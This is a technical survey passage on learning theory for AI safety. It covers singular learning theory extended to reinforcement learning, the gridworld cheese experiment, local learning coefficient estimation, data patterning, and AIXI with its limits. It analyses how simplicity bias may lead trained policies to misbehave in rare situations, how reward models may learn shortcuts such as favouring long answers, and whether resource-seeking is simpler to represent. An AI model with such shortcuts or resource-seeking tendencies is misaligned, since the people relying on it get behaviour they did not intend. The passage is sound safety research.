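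Results that cover inputs unlike the training data usually cover one specific kind of change. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) considers inputs longer than those in training, for the type of network behind current language models. One of its results assumes that tokens are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If two models differ by at most a small amount ε on average on sufficiently long training inputs, they differ by at most order √ε on longer ones. So a model that closely matches the correct function on the shorter inputs will also match it fairly well on the longer ones. The result requires the token distribution to stay the same, so it gives no guarantee if the subject matter or the writers' purposes change.

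| Theory | What it can provide | Main conditions | Behaviour off the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes bounds | An upper limit on average loss, after training | New data from the same source as the training data; a short description of the network | Not covered |
| Length-generalisation bounds | An upper limit on average error for longer inputs | Close agreement on sufficiently long training inputs; in one result, independent tokens from a fixed distribution | Covered for changes in length only |
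| Compositional sparsity | The existence of a deep network of manageable size | An efficiently computable target; further structure if training is to find the network | Not covered, since the result does not identify which network training finds |
| Neural tangent kernel | The trained network's output for every input | Extreme width; squared error and small steps; almost fixed features | Covered, but only for networks that meet these conditions |
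| Convergence proof for neural policy gradients | A limit on the regret of at least one policy produced in training | Very wide networks with one hidden layer; independent samples; suitable value functions; coverage of the states the best policy visits | Not covered |
| Laws from learning mechanics | Predictions of averages such as loss and curvature | Networks and data similar to those on which experimenters have checked the law | Not covered in general |

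## Singular learning theory extended to reinforcement learning

The convergence proof for neural policy gradients applies only while a network's features stay almost fixed. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, does not have this restriction. It describes an idealised learner that keeps a probability distribution over all settings of a network's parameters, and predicts which settings that learner will favour as data accumulate. Most of its results concern prediction from examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the central result to reinforcement learning, where it describes a trade-off between a policy's regret and its complexity. A theory of this kind could help predict which policy training will produce, which a bound on regret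 can't do. However, the theorem is about the idealised learner, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent.

### Singular models and free energy

In a regular statistical model, every small change to the parameters changes the predictions, and the posterior approaches a bell curve around one best setting. Formally, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to small parameter changes in each direction, is invertible. Neural networks fail this condition, and statisticians call models that fail it singular. In the toy network f(x) = a·w·x, for example, the parameter pairs (1, 3) and (2, 1.5) both compute the function 3x, as does any other pair with a·w = 3. No amount of data can distinguish these pairs, so the best settings form a curve instead of a point. Large networks have far more of this redundancy.

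Some minima are flatter than others, so more of the parameter settings around them have close to the lowest loss. Suppose a single parameter θ has its best value at 0, and call a setting near-best if its loss is within ε of the minimum. If the loss is θ², the near-best settings run from −√ε to √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is θ⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, the length is 2ε^(1/4). With ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2. In general, the volume of near-best settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC is 1/2 for θ² and 1/4 for θ⁴.

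The same definition works for many parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss (u + v)², which has two parameters but λ = 1/2, because only their sum matters. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, while a regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. A low LLC therefore means that the data determine few of the network's parameters. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) adds that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave the LLC unchanged, so rescaling the parameters does not alter it.

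The LLC matters because it affects the posterior. After n examples, the posterior probability of a region U of parameter space is proportional to

Z(U) = ∫_U e^(−nL(θ))·φ(θ) dθ

where L is the average loss on the examples, measured as a negative log probability, and φ is the prior density. Let L₀ be the lowest loss in the region. Every setting carries at least the penalty e^(−nL₀), and those whose loss exceeds L₀ by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. What remains of the integral is about the volume of settings within 1/n of the minimum, which is proportional to n^(−λ). So Z is roughly e^(−nL₀)·n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm, the free energy, is

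F ≈ nL₀ + λ·ln n

With a constant prior density of 1 and n = 10,000, the integral is 0.0177 for the one-parameter loss θ² and 0.181 for θ⁴. The two minima fit the data equally well, but the flatter one, that of θ⁴, gets about ten times the posterior probability.

The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. Free energy is approximately the loss times the number of samples, n, plus the local learning coefficient (LLC) times ln n. Since n grows much faster than ln n, the more accurate of two solutions always gets more probability once there is enough data. With less data, a less accurate solution can get more if its LLC is low enough.

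### From loss to regret

Reinforcement learning does not fit this framework directly, because a reward is not a probability and the learner's policy affects which data it sees. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) names the second problem as one that any theory of how data shape networks would have to solve.

Elliott and colleagues handle rewards with an established correspondence between control and prediction, which gives each outcome a probability proportional to e^(−cost). Their data are trajectories, each a complete record of one episode. The cost of a trajectory τ is its shortfall,

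g(τ) = V*(s₀) − r(τ)

where r(τ) is the total discounted reward and V*(s₀) is the best expected total from the same starting state. The regret G(w) of a policy with parameters w is the average of g over the trajectories it produces.

The learner must also judge a candidate policy from episodes that other policies produced, such as its own earlier versions. It does so by weighting each episode:

G_n(w) = (1/n)·Σᵢ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)]·g(τᵢ)

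Here q_w(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the candidate, and wᵢ is the policy that produced the i-th episode. Suppose an earlier policy turned left twice in an episode, each time with probability 0.5, and the candidate would turn left with probability 0.9 each time. The episode is 0.81/0.25 = 3.24 times as likely under the candidate, so its shortfall is multiplied by 3.24. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the learner does not need to know them. On average, the estimate G_n(w) equals the true regret.

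Putting this estimate in place of the loss gives the generalised posterior, which is proportional to e^(−nG_n(w))·φ(w). The theorem then states that, for a small enough region U around a local minimum w₀ of the regret,

F_n(U) = n·G_n(w₀) + λ·ln n + smaller terms

where λ now measures how fast the volume of settings with near-minimal regret shrinks.

The first assumption is that no possible trajectory has a negative shortfall. This holds if the environment is deterministic and some setting of the network gives an optimal policy, because no episode can then earn more reward than the best policy would from the same start. Randomness in the environment can break the assumption. If a safe option gives a reward of 0.5 and a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.4, the best expected reward is 0.5, but a winning gamble gives 1, a shortfall of −0.5. A language model that solves mathematics problems for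 an automatic checker may satisfy the assumption, since the only randomness is in its own choice of words, but a robot among people does not. Edmund Lau found an error in the original formulation of this assumption, and Elliott and colleagues say that allowing for more randomness will need new techniques.

The other assumption limits the noise in the regret estimate. Near w₀, the mean squared difference between an episode's contributions to the estimate under w and w₀ must be at most a constant times the true difference in regret. The first assumption guarantees this at the best policies, but at other local minima it has to be verified separately. This matters because the theory is most interesting when used to compare an optimal policy with a worse one. A version of the formula that uses the true regret instead of the estimate does not need this assumption.

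### When a simpler policy wins

Suppose a simple policy has a regret that is δG higher than that of a complex policy, and the complex policy has an LLC that is δλ higher. Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

F(simple) − F(complex) ≈ n·δG − δλ·ln n

The simple policy has more posterior probability while this difference is negative. The two policies are level at a critical sample size n*, where

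n* / ln n* = δλ / δG

The gridworld experiment described below gave mean LLC estimates of 126.17 for a simple policy and 328.69 for a better, more complex one, so δλ is 202.52. If the regret gap is 0.05, the ratio is about 4,050 and n* is about 43,000 episodes. At 10,000 episodes, the difference in free energy is 500 − 1,865 = −1,365, which makes the simple policy more probable by a factor of e^1365. At 100,000 episodes, the difference is 5,000 − 2,332 = 2,668, which favours the complex policy. This sudden shift in probability is called a Bayesian phase transition. The figure of 43,000 is an illustration rather than a prediction for gradient descent, because the gap of 0.05 is assumed, the calculation leaves out the smaller terms, and no theorem converts n into a number of training steps.

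### The cheese-in-the-corner experiment

Elliott and colleagues looked for similar transitions in networks that learned by gradient descent. In their environment, a mouse moves around a 13 × 13 grid with walls along its edge, leaving 11 × 11 open cells. The episode ends when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese and receives a reward of 1, discounted by a factor γ for each extra step. The cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and in a random cell with probability α. The mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the experimenters could calculate each policy's regret exactly. The policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method.

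An automatic test detected all three of the phases below in 23 of 25 networks trained from different random seeds with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.42 | 5.65 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.17 | 47.04 |
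| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 |

Regret stayed roughly level within each phase. Between phases, it fell quickly and the LLC estimate rose quickly. This matches the prediction that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. However, the LLC estimates for each phase are widely spread, so a high estimate from phase two could exceed a low one from phase three.

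The LLC estimate is not just a linear rescaling of the regret. If it were, the average points for the three phases would lie on a straight line, and a statistical test across the 23 runs rejected this (p ≈ 0.0001). The estimate also did not just track the overall size of the network's weights, which rose steadily and showed no steps.

Another test is especially relevant to safety. The experimenters re-estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the phase two and phase three policies are both optimal. The estimate often jumped, or began to change at a different rate, when the network passed from phase two to phase three. Sometimes it reflected a change that was not visible in the mouse's behaviour in those episodes. These estimates varied much more than the others, both within and between runs, so they cannot yet reliably detect such changes.

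Not every run followed the simple sequence. The experimenters chose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 because the most runs showed both transitions at those values. They also tried twelve combinations of α and γ, with 14 or 15 seeds each. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the networks always went straight from phase one to phase three, and with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7 some did. The theory allows this, since an intermediate policy need not have the lowest free energy at any sample size. A few runs also passed through another partial solution, which was optimal only when the cheese lay to one side of the mouse.

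The timing raises a harder question. Elliott and colleagues expected a larger α to increase the incentive to leave phase one, since the cheese is then more often away from the corner. But they fitted the number of training steps before the switch from phase one to phase two as

−180.2 + 687.9·α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

According to this formula, raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 delays the switch by about 138 steps, so a stronger incentive in the regret does not always produce an earlier transition.

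The LLC estimate drifted down within phase three in every run, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. The experimenters interpret this as gradient descent finding simpler representations of the same policy. This fits the formula, because lower complexity at equal regret means lower free energy. But it also means that the LLC depends on the particular parameters, so two networks that behave identically can have different LLCs.

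### What this means for safety proofs

According to Elliott and colleagues, alignment guarantees generally assume that training gets near enough to an optimal policy, which is safe. Their theorem shows how this can fail for the idealised learner. If δG is the largest regret the argument allows, a policy just beyond that limit can still be more probable than the optimal one when

δλ > (n / ln n)·δG

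Suppose the parcel robot's argument allows a regret of 0.02. After 10,000 episodes, a policy with that regret can be favored over the optimal policy if its LLC is lower by more than about 22. After a million episodes, the difference has to exceed about 1,450. More training helps, but the amount needed depends on how complex the safe policy is compared with the alternatives, which engineers do not usually know.

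The required difference in LLC is proportional to δG, so the hardest policies to rule out are those with only slightly higher average regret. These may include policies that behave well except in rare situations. In the gridworld, the phase-two policy never reaches cheese that is below it or to its right. This happens in about 71% of random placements and reduces the expected reward per random placement by about 0.62. If the cheese were in a random cell in only one episode in a thousand, the regret gap would be about 0.0006 and, with the same LLCs, n* would be about 5 million. With α = 0, the two policies have equal regret and no amount of data favours the complex one. Networks trained with α = 0 do learn to head for the corner wherever the cheese is.

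Assuming that a trained policy is "near enough to optimal" is therefore risky. Engineers can avoid the assumption by measuring the finished policy's regret, as in the robot's 10,000 test runs. But if the measured regret is at most 0.02, they still don't know which of the policies within that limit training produced, and that depends partly on the simplicity bias.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had already made this argument for supervised learning. They hold that most alignment methods, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and training on human feedback, work by shaping the training data. The data shape the computations that form inside the network, which determine its behaviour in new situations. Even if the intended behaviour is the unique best solution for the data, a network may learn a shortcut that follows the specification in most cases. They expect this to be a problem for human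 values, which involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. They also warn that pruning a network or rounding its parameters to fit a small device tends to trade accuracy for lower complexity.

Elliott and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score answers. Such a model may learn to favour longer answers if this rule fits the preferences about as well as a true judgement of quality. They suggest more tentatively that seeking resources could be simpler to represent than many separate strategies for individual tasks.

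A bias towards simplicity can also help. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, the transformers first approached a solution that worked on new problems, then moved to one that had memorised the training problems. The memorising solution had the higher estimated LLC. Whether the bias is dangerous depends on whether the intended behaviour is simpler than the alternatives. The claim that human values are too complex to benefit from this bias is based on plausibility rather than a comparison of LLCs.

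### The posterior and gradient descent

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent does not necessarily find the parameters that the posterior makes most probable. The idealised learner can move its probability from one region to a distant one as soon as their free energies cross. Gradient descent can't jump like this, so it may remain near a poor solution long after a better one has become more probable. Research in this area relies on the hypothesis that each sudden change in training corresponds to a Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions. Elliott and colleagues treat their experiment as a test of the qualitative pattern and leave the relationship between these changes and Bayesian phase transitions as an open problem.

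In the experiments, the two processes can differ widely. With α = 0.6, the regret gap between phases two and three is about 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.37, and the formula gives an n* of about 4,600 episodes. Each training step used 9,600 parallel environments, so the idealised learner would switch within the first step. But in the run shown in detail, the network was still in phase two after 2,000 steps and at least 19 million episodes.

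Part of the mismatch comes from the unit of reward. In supervised learning, the loss is a log probability, which fixes its scale, but reward has no natural scale. A reward of 10 for the cheese instead of 1 would multiply δG by ten and reduce n* in the earlier illustration from about 43,000 to about 3,300, without changing which policies are better. The formula can indicate which policies compete and in what order they might appear, but the sample size at which one replaces another depends partly on the choice of units.

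Poor coverage, which also limited the proof for neural policy gradients, may also explain why phase two lasts so long. A mouse that almost never moves down or right collects almost no episodes that show the benefit of doing so. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from one based on complexity.

The theorem's technical conditions do not quite match the experiment either. The proof requires the policy to depend on the parameters through functions that have a convergent power series around every point. The network used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so has a corner at zero, where no such series exists. The network's final step also gives every action a probability above zero, so the network can approach an optimal policy but never equal one. The theorem therefore did not guarantee the staircases observed in the experiment.

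A deeper concern is that, by this theory's measure, the same policy can be simple in one architecture and complex in another. Suppose a parameter w controls a policy and the regret is w², so λ is 1/2. If a designer builds the same range of policies with w = v³, the regret becomes v⁶ and λ falls to 1/6. The LLC is stable under smooth changes of coordinates whose inverses are also smooth, but the inverse of cubing is not smooth at zero. Free energy alone therefore can't explain why the solutions that networks favour tend to work on new data, or show that people would call those solutions simple. A composite argument could use a measure tied to one architecture, since it concerns a particular network, but it would need the LLCs of rival policies that training has not produced, as well as the LLC of the policy that engineers can examine.

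### Estimating the LLC in practice

Nobody can calculate the LLC exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it. They start at the trained parameters and take many small steps, each combining the slope of the loss or regret, random noise, and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is the average amount by which the loss or regret exceeds its starting value during these steps, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the steps avoid high values. If the trained parameters are in a narrow valley, the noise raises the loss in many directions and the estimate is high.

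The estimate depends on the sampler's settings. If the pull is too weak, the sampler may improve the policy or drift to a generic one. If it is too strong, noise hides the differences in regret. Elliott and colleagues used five chains of 6,000 steps for each checkpoint, which took about five hours of processor time, and multiplied the average increase by 1,000. Their mean estimate of 328.69 in phase three therefore corresponds to an average increase in regret of about 0.33. That is close to the 0.37 gap between phases two and three, and large given that the highest possible reward is 1. The sampled policies were often much worse than the trained one, whereas the definition of λ concerns parameters whose regret is almost equal to the minimum. The estimates seem to rank the phases correctly, but they are probably poor substitutes for the exact λ in calculating n*.

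Ji and colleagues found a similar problem in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. With the standard pull, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the result depended only on the prior. For a bowl-shaped loss they give the contribution of each direction as

½ · k/(1 + k)

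where k combines the curvature in that direction with the sampler's settings. A direction with k = 100 contributes 0.495, close to the theoretical 1/2. If different settings lower k to 1, the same direction contributes 0.25.

They then confined the sampling to a region where the predictions stayed the same, and tested whether the geometry of the loss agreed with the network's mechanism. They used a task with a known solution, matching nested brackets, and identified the components responsible by intervening on them. They measured all 144 components of the model at 154 points in training. The median rank correlation between changes in curvature and changes in a component's causal effect was 0.51. However, much of this correlation reflected a trend shared by the whole model, and one count of constrained directions did not track the growth of components already in the mechanism. The geometry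 carries information about how a model computes, but it can't yet replace direct tests of the components.

Exact mathematics offers a check only for much smaller networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on the LLC at singular points, where an earlier formula does not directly apply. In some cases, the earlier formula gives values that differ greatly from the known LLCs.

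### Susceptibilities and patterning

Researchers have begun to use the posterior to study, and then change, how training data affects a network. A susceptibility measures how much a quantity averaged over the posterior would change if the data distribution changed slightly. The quantity might be the loss on a test set, or the loss when only one part of the network varies. Researchers can estimate susceptibilities by sampling around a trained network, without retraining it for each change to the data.

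Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the calculation. They start with a desired change in the network and look for a change in the data that should produce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that giving 1% more weight to one group of training examples lowers the loss on test A by 0.02 and raises it on test B by 0.005. Giving 1% more weight to a second group raises the loss on A by 0.01 and lowers it on B by 0.01. To lower the loss on A by 0.03 and leave B unchanged, the weights a and b must satisfy

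−0.02a + 0.01b = −0.03 and 0.005a − 0.01b = 0

The solution is 2% more weight for the first group and 1% more for the second. This calculation assumes that effects add up in proportion, which is reasonable only for small changes.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the method to a reward model that learned to rely on surface features of answers. These features do predict which answer people chose in the training data, so collecting more of the same data would not remove the bias. The procedure estimates susceptibilities, which measure how the loss on each part of a benchmark would respond to extra weight on each training pair. It then uses these estimates to reweight the pairs and retrains the model on the reweighted data. Retraining is an important test of the approach because the susceptibilities describe the posterior, whereas the new model comes from gradient descent.

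Ji and colleagues report that researchers have estimated LLCs and related quantities for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and for a reward model with 9 billion. This work concerns prediction and scoring, not agents that learn by acting. For reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues propose varying the reward or the starting situations and measuring how the posterior responds. In the gridworld, that could mean using susceptibilities to choose how often the cheese appears away from the corner. The purpose would be similar to that of training methods that seek out high-regret situations. AISI lists as open the more basic question of whether LLCs measured during training can predict sudden changes in a language model's capabilities or honesty.

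## What proofs about ideal agents assume

Line 1 of a composite argument comes from claims about learning, but line 3 has to come from a theory of agents. Kosoy starts her theory from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Theorems about AIXI show how much mathematicians can prove when computing power is unlimited, and AIXI's weaknesses show what is still needed before such theorems could apply to a trained network.

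### How AIXI chooses its actions

AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the environment turns actions into observations and rewards. Before any data arrive, a program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)). This is the Solomonoff prior, and it makes Occam's razor precise, because each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight. After each observation, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced something else. It then takes the first action of the policy π with the highest value of

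V(π) = Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p))·R(π, p)

The sum is over the remaining programs, which for simplicity are deterministic, and R(π, p) is the total reward π would collect from now on if p were the true environment. Because this total includes later rewards, an action can be worth taking for what it reveals about the environment.

Suppose an agent can pull a left or a right lever, and only three programs matter. In a 10-bit program, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. An 11-bit program reverses this, and in a 12-bit program the reward alternates between the levers, starting with the left. The programs' weights are in the proportion 4 : 2 : 1, so the left lever has a 5/7 chance (about 71%) of giving the first reward. Either pull would reveal the same information, so AIXI pulls the left lever because it is more likely to give a reward. If it does, the agent rules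 out the 11-bit program and becomes 80% confident that the left lever will give a reward again.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. The result is nearly true by definition, since AIXI is the policy that maximises this average.

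Prediction alone has a stronger guarantee. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), when Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, its number of mistakes is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. If that program has 100 bits, the method makes on the order of 100 mistakes, however long the sequence continues. An agent that acts has no such guarantee for its rewards, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes.

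An unlucky prior can trap AIXI in a routine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy as long as the policy's expected reward does not fall too close to zero. Suppose the prior assigns 90% probability to a world where any departure from the routine ends all reward. If the routine yields 0.5 per step and the maximum is 1, departing has an expected reward of at most 0.1 per step. The agent never departs, so it never learns that its belief is false. An unfortunate choice of the programming language used to measure program lengths is enough to produce such a prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can alleviate the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true.

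In an argument that combines the two theories, proving that a network is Bayes-optimal would establish little unless we also knew the prior. In a trained network, the corresponding unknown is the inductive bias.

AIXI is also uncomputable. Kosoy explained to Petillo that this is because a single hypothesis can take arbitrarily long to run. Some programs never halt, and no algorithm can identify all of them. The number of hypotheses is not the reason, since efficient algorithms can learn a Markov decision process with n states even though the number of possible processes is exponentially large. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes a computable variant based on the Speed Prior, which takes computing time into account, but Kosoy finds that agents with such limits are typically still far too slow to use.

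AIXI is also not safe. It maximises whatever reward it receives, and giving it the right reward would still be a hard problem. Kosoy calls it perfect only in the sense that, under its assumptions, it is the most powerful agent one could imagine.

### Traps

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 status report, lists the problems that keep AIXI from being an adequate theory of agents. A theory that combines deep learning theory with agent theory must also solve each of them, because a real system has limited computing power, acts in one particular world and can do permanent damage there.

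A trap is an irreversible transition, and Kosoy uses two environments to show what traps do to regret bounds. With rewards of 1 and 0, the example works as follows. In environment 1, action A leads to a state that pays 1 in every later round, and action B leads to a state that pays 0. In environment 2, the results are the other way round. A policy that chooses A with probability q has an expected regret after T rounds of

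(1 − q)·T in environment 1 and q·T in environment 2

In at least one of the two environments, the agent's regret after T rounds is T/2 or more, so its average regret per round never falls below 0.5. Experience can't help, because the first action determines all later rewards. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, so they include pairs like this one, and no regret bound below T/2 can hold for all of them.

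A Bayes-optimal policy still exists. An agent that is 60% sure it is in environment 1 should choose A and expect 0.6 per round, but if it is in environment 2, it loses everything. Line 1 needs a bound that holds in the actual environment, so it must either assume there are no traps or include some knowledge of where they are. Other agents make this harder because they remember what someone has done to them.

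Traps also make the Bayes-optimal policy infeasible to compute. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that even approximating it is NP-hard, including for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. For example, suppose an agent must set 100 switches in order, each once, to up or down. It has 400 equally likely hypotheses, and each names three switch settings, any one of which starts the machine and brings reward forever. If none of the three occurs, the machine breaks permanently. Until the machine starts, the agent follows one fixed list of settings, so its chance of success is the share of the 400 hypotheses that the list satisfies. Finding the best list is maximum satisfiability, which is NP-hard. If the agent could reset the machine and try again, two attempts would be enough, one with every switch up and one with every switch down.

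Kosoy suggests that an agent could start with actions already known to be safe and use them to discover others. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* observes that people deal with traps similarly. They predict traps from a model of the world, then test the model with the easiest, least dangerous experiment. Both ideas require that harmless tests exist. There are none in the two-environment example, but there may be many in a warehouse. For the parcel robot, the linking assumption could be a concrete claim, such as that stopping is always safe.

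### Password guessing

Ruling out traps is not enough to give good bounds. Suppose a terminal requires a 20-bit password, and the agent enters one bit per step. A wrong password clears the terminal. The right one gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent leaves it in place. The agent can get from any state to any other in about 20 steps (the diameter D), so nothing it does is irreversible. The environment is also simple to describe, with a complexity K of perhaps 200 bits, including the password.

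A regret bound that grows moderately with these quantities, such as D·√(K·T), does not hold here. After a million steps, that bound would limit regret to about 283,000. But a million steps allow only 50,000 attempts at 1,048,576 possible passwords, so the agent has less than a 5% chance of finding the right one, and its expected regret is about 976,000. Each further bit in the password doubles the number of possible passwords, while K and D rise by only one.

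The encryption circuit posed a different difficulty, because its examples contained enough information but the computation was infeasible. More computing power doesn't help with a password, because the system can learn whether it is correct only by trying it. Kosoy proposes to separate the structured information in an environment, such as its laws, from the random information, and to guarantee fast learning only for the structured part. Engineers who relied on such a bound would have to check that nothing dangerous in the real environment depends on an arbitrary detail that the system could discover only by trial.

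### A world outside the hypotheses

A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. An agent with limited computing power can use only hypotheses that are simple enough to plan with, and the real world is too complex to be one of them. The mismatch is especially clear when the world contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ends. Even AIXI's hypotheses exclude a world that contains another AIXI, because such a world is not computable. One proposed fix gives every agent access to a "reflective oracle", but it works only if they all use the same oracle, as if one designer had coordinated them.

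Newcomb's problem is an extreme case of nonrealizability, and Kosoy treats it as one rather than as a separate puzzle about rationality. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. The agent can't simulate the predictor, because the predictor is simulating the agent.

### Values, viewpoint and the definition of an agent

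AIXI's reward is part of what it observes, but people also care about things they never observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria. This is the problem of value ontology. An obvious repair is to score each observation by the average value of the worlds that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. Suppose a health agency's dashboard shows no malaria cases. The agent assigns a 90% probability to the disease being gone, which has value 1, and 10% to clinics having stopped reporting, which has value 0, so it scores the observation at 0.9. A theorem can guarantee that the agent obtains high scores, but each score is an average over possible worlds, and if the clinics have in fact stopped reporting, the true value is 0.

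Another problem is Cartesian privilege, which means that AIXI's hypotheses give the agent a special place in the universe. Physicists call a theory simple when short equations govern particles or fields. AIXI measures the simplicity of programs that compute the agent's observations from its actions, which is more like looking for the simplest equations for the colours on one person's retina. Kosoy argues that this has pathological consequences. A composite theory in which a network is biased towards simple hypotheses would have to specify the terms in which they are simple.

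The linking assumptions also require a way to decide which systems are agents. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its expected reward under the Solomonoff prior, which AIXI maximizes. However, the score depends on the programming language used to define the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that changing the language can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The score also presupposes a particular reward, but engineers examining a trained network would want to find out what goal it pursues, if any. They can't settle this by finding a goal that fits the network's behavior, because every policy is optimal for a goal that rewards following exactly that policy.

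### The frugal universal prior

Kosoy hopes to replace the Solomonoff prior with the frugal universal prior. Like the Solomonoff prior, it should favour simple hypotheses and be rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world, but it should also make planning and learning feasible. For each hypothesis, an algorithm should be able to find an approximately optimal policy in feasible time, such as time polynomial in the lengths of the history and the hypothesis's description. If there are no traps, a feasible algorithm should also be able to learn the true hypothesis with a good regret bound.

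Existing priors meet only some of these conditions. Priors over Markov decision processes with few states permit efficient learning when there are no traps, but they usually do not favour simplicity and are far too limited to describe the world. A room with 100 objects that can each be in 10 states has 10^100 possible states, and the data and computation needed to learn a general Markov decision process grow with the number of states.

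If the objects do not affect one another, 100 separate tables with 10 states each describe the same room with 1,000 entries. Kosoy therefore looks for a language that builds models out of parts. One candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, has one operation for combining parts that do not interact and another for arranging processes by time scale. An algorithm can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the model's description. As of 2023, regret bounds for the language were left for further research. A real room, where objects collide and people move them, also needs more than these two operations. Kosoy conjectures that transformers already learn such a prior, which, if true, would connect the missing agent theory directly to deep learning.

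### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's approach to nonrealizability. A hypothesis no longer has to give exact probabilities for everything. For each action it gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and the environment may use any of them. The agent values an action a by its expected reward r under the least favourable distribution μ in the set M(a):

f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r]

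It then picks the action with the highest value.

Suppose the parcel robot can take a private corridor, where it arrives on time with probability 0.6, or a corridor it shares with people, where the probability is between 0.4 and 0.9 depending on what the people do. The robot compares the worst cases, 0.6 and 0.4, and takes the private corridor. A Bayesian who considered every value in the range equally likely would estimate 0.65 and take the shared corridor. The cautious choice makes sense if people's behaviour may change from day to day, or in response to the robot, in ways that no hypothesis describes.

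*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) allows for this. The environment can choose a different distribution from the set in every round and react to the whole history. Regret is measured against the best worst-case value, here 0.6 per delivery, or 600 in 1,000 deliveries. If deliveries through the shared corridor in fact succeed 90% of the time, a robot that never uses it completes about 300 fewer deliveries than it could have, but still has no regret by this measure.

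This standard doesn't necessarily permit excessive caution, because the hypothesis class can contain several true hypotheses. If a true hypothesis gives the shared corridor a success rate of at least 0.85, the standard rises to 0.85. A learner with low regret on every hypothesis in the class must do about as well as the most favourable true one permits. If every true hypothesis in the class allows a disaster whatever the agent does, the standard is zero and the guarantee is empty. The class must therefore still contain a true and useful hypothesis, but that hypothesis can be partial, with exact probabilities for the robot's wheels and wide limits on the probabilities for the people.

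The algorithm keeps an estimate of the outcomes and repeatedly chooses actions that either yield high reward or help to distinguish the hypotheses. The estimate comes from an imaginary prediction market in which each hypothesis is a bettor with some wealth. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would profit reliably until its wealth exceeded the total, which is impossible. With a million hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the accumulated squared error relative to a true hypothesis is at most ln(2 × 10⁶/0.01), or about 19, over any number of rounds.

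An estimate can be accurate in this sense and still be too optimistic. For example, a true hypothesis might imply that an option's payoff is at least 0.7. If the real payoff is 0.8, an estimate that stays at 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

They apply the theory to two cases. In robust linear bandits, where linear equations limit the possible outcomes of each option, regret grows as √T, and its dependence on the number Z of dimensions of the hypothesis space falls from Z² in Kosoy's earlier work to Z. In robust Markov decision processes with a finite table of states, they prove a regret bound of the order of

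H·√(S³·A·T)

for T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, leaving out logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). A hundredfold increase in T now multiplies the limit by 10 instead of about 22.

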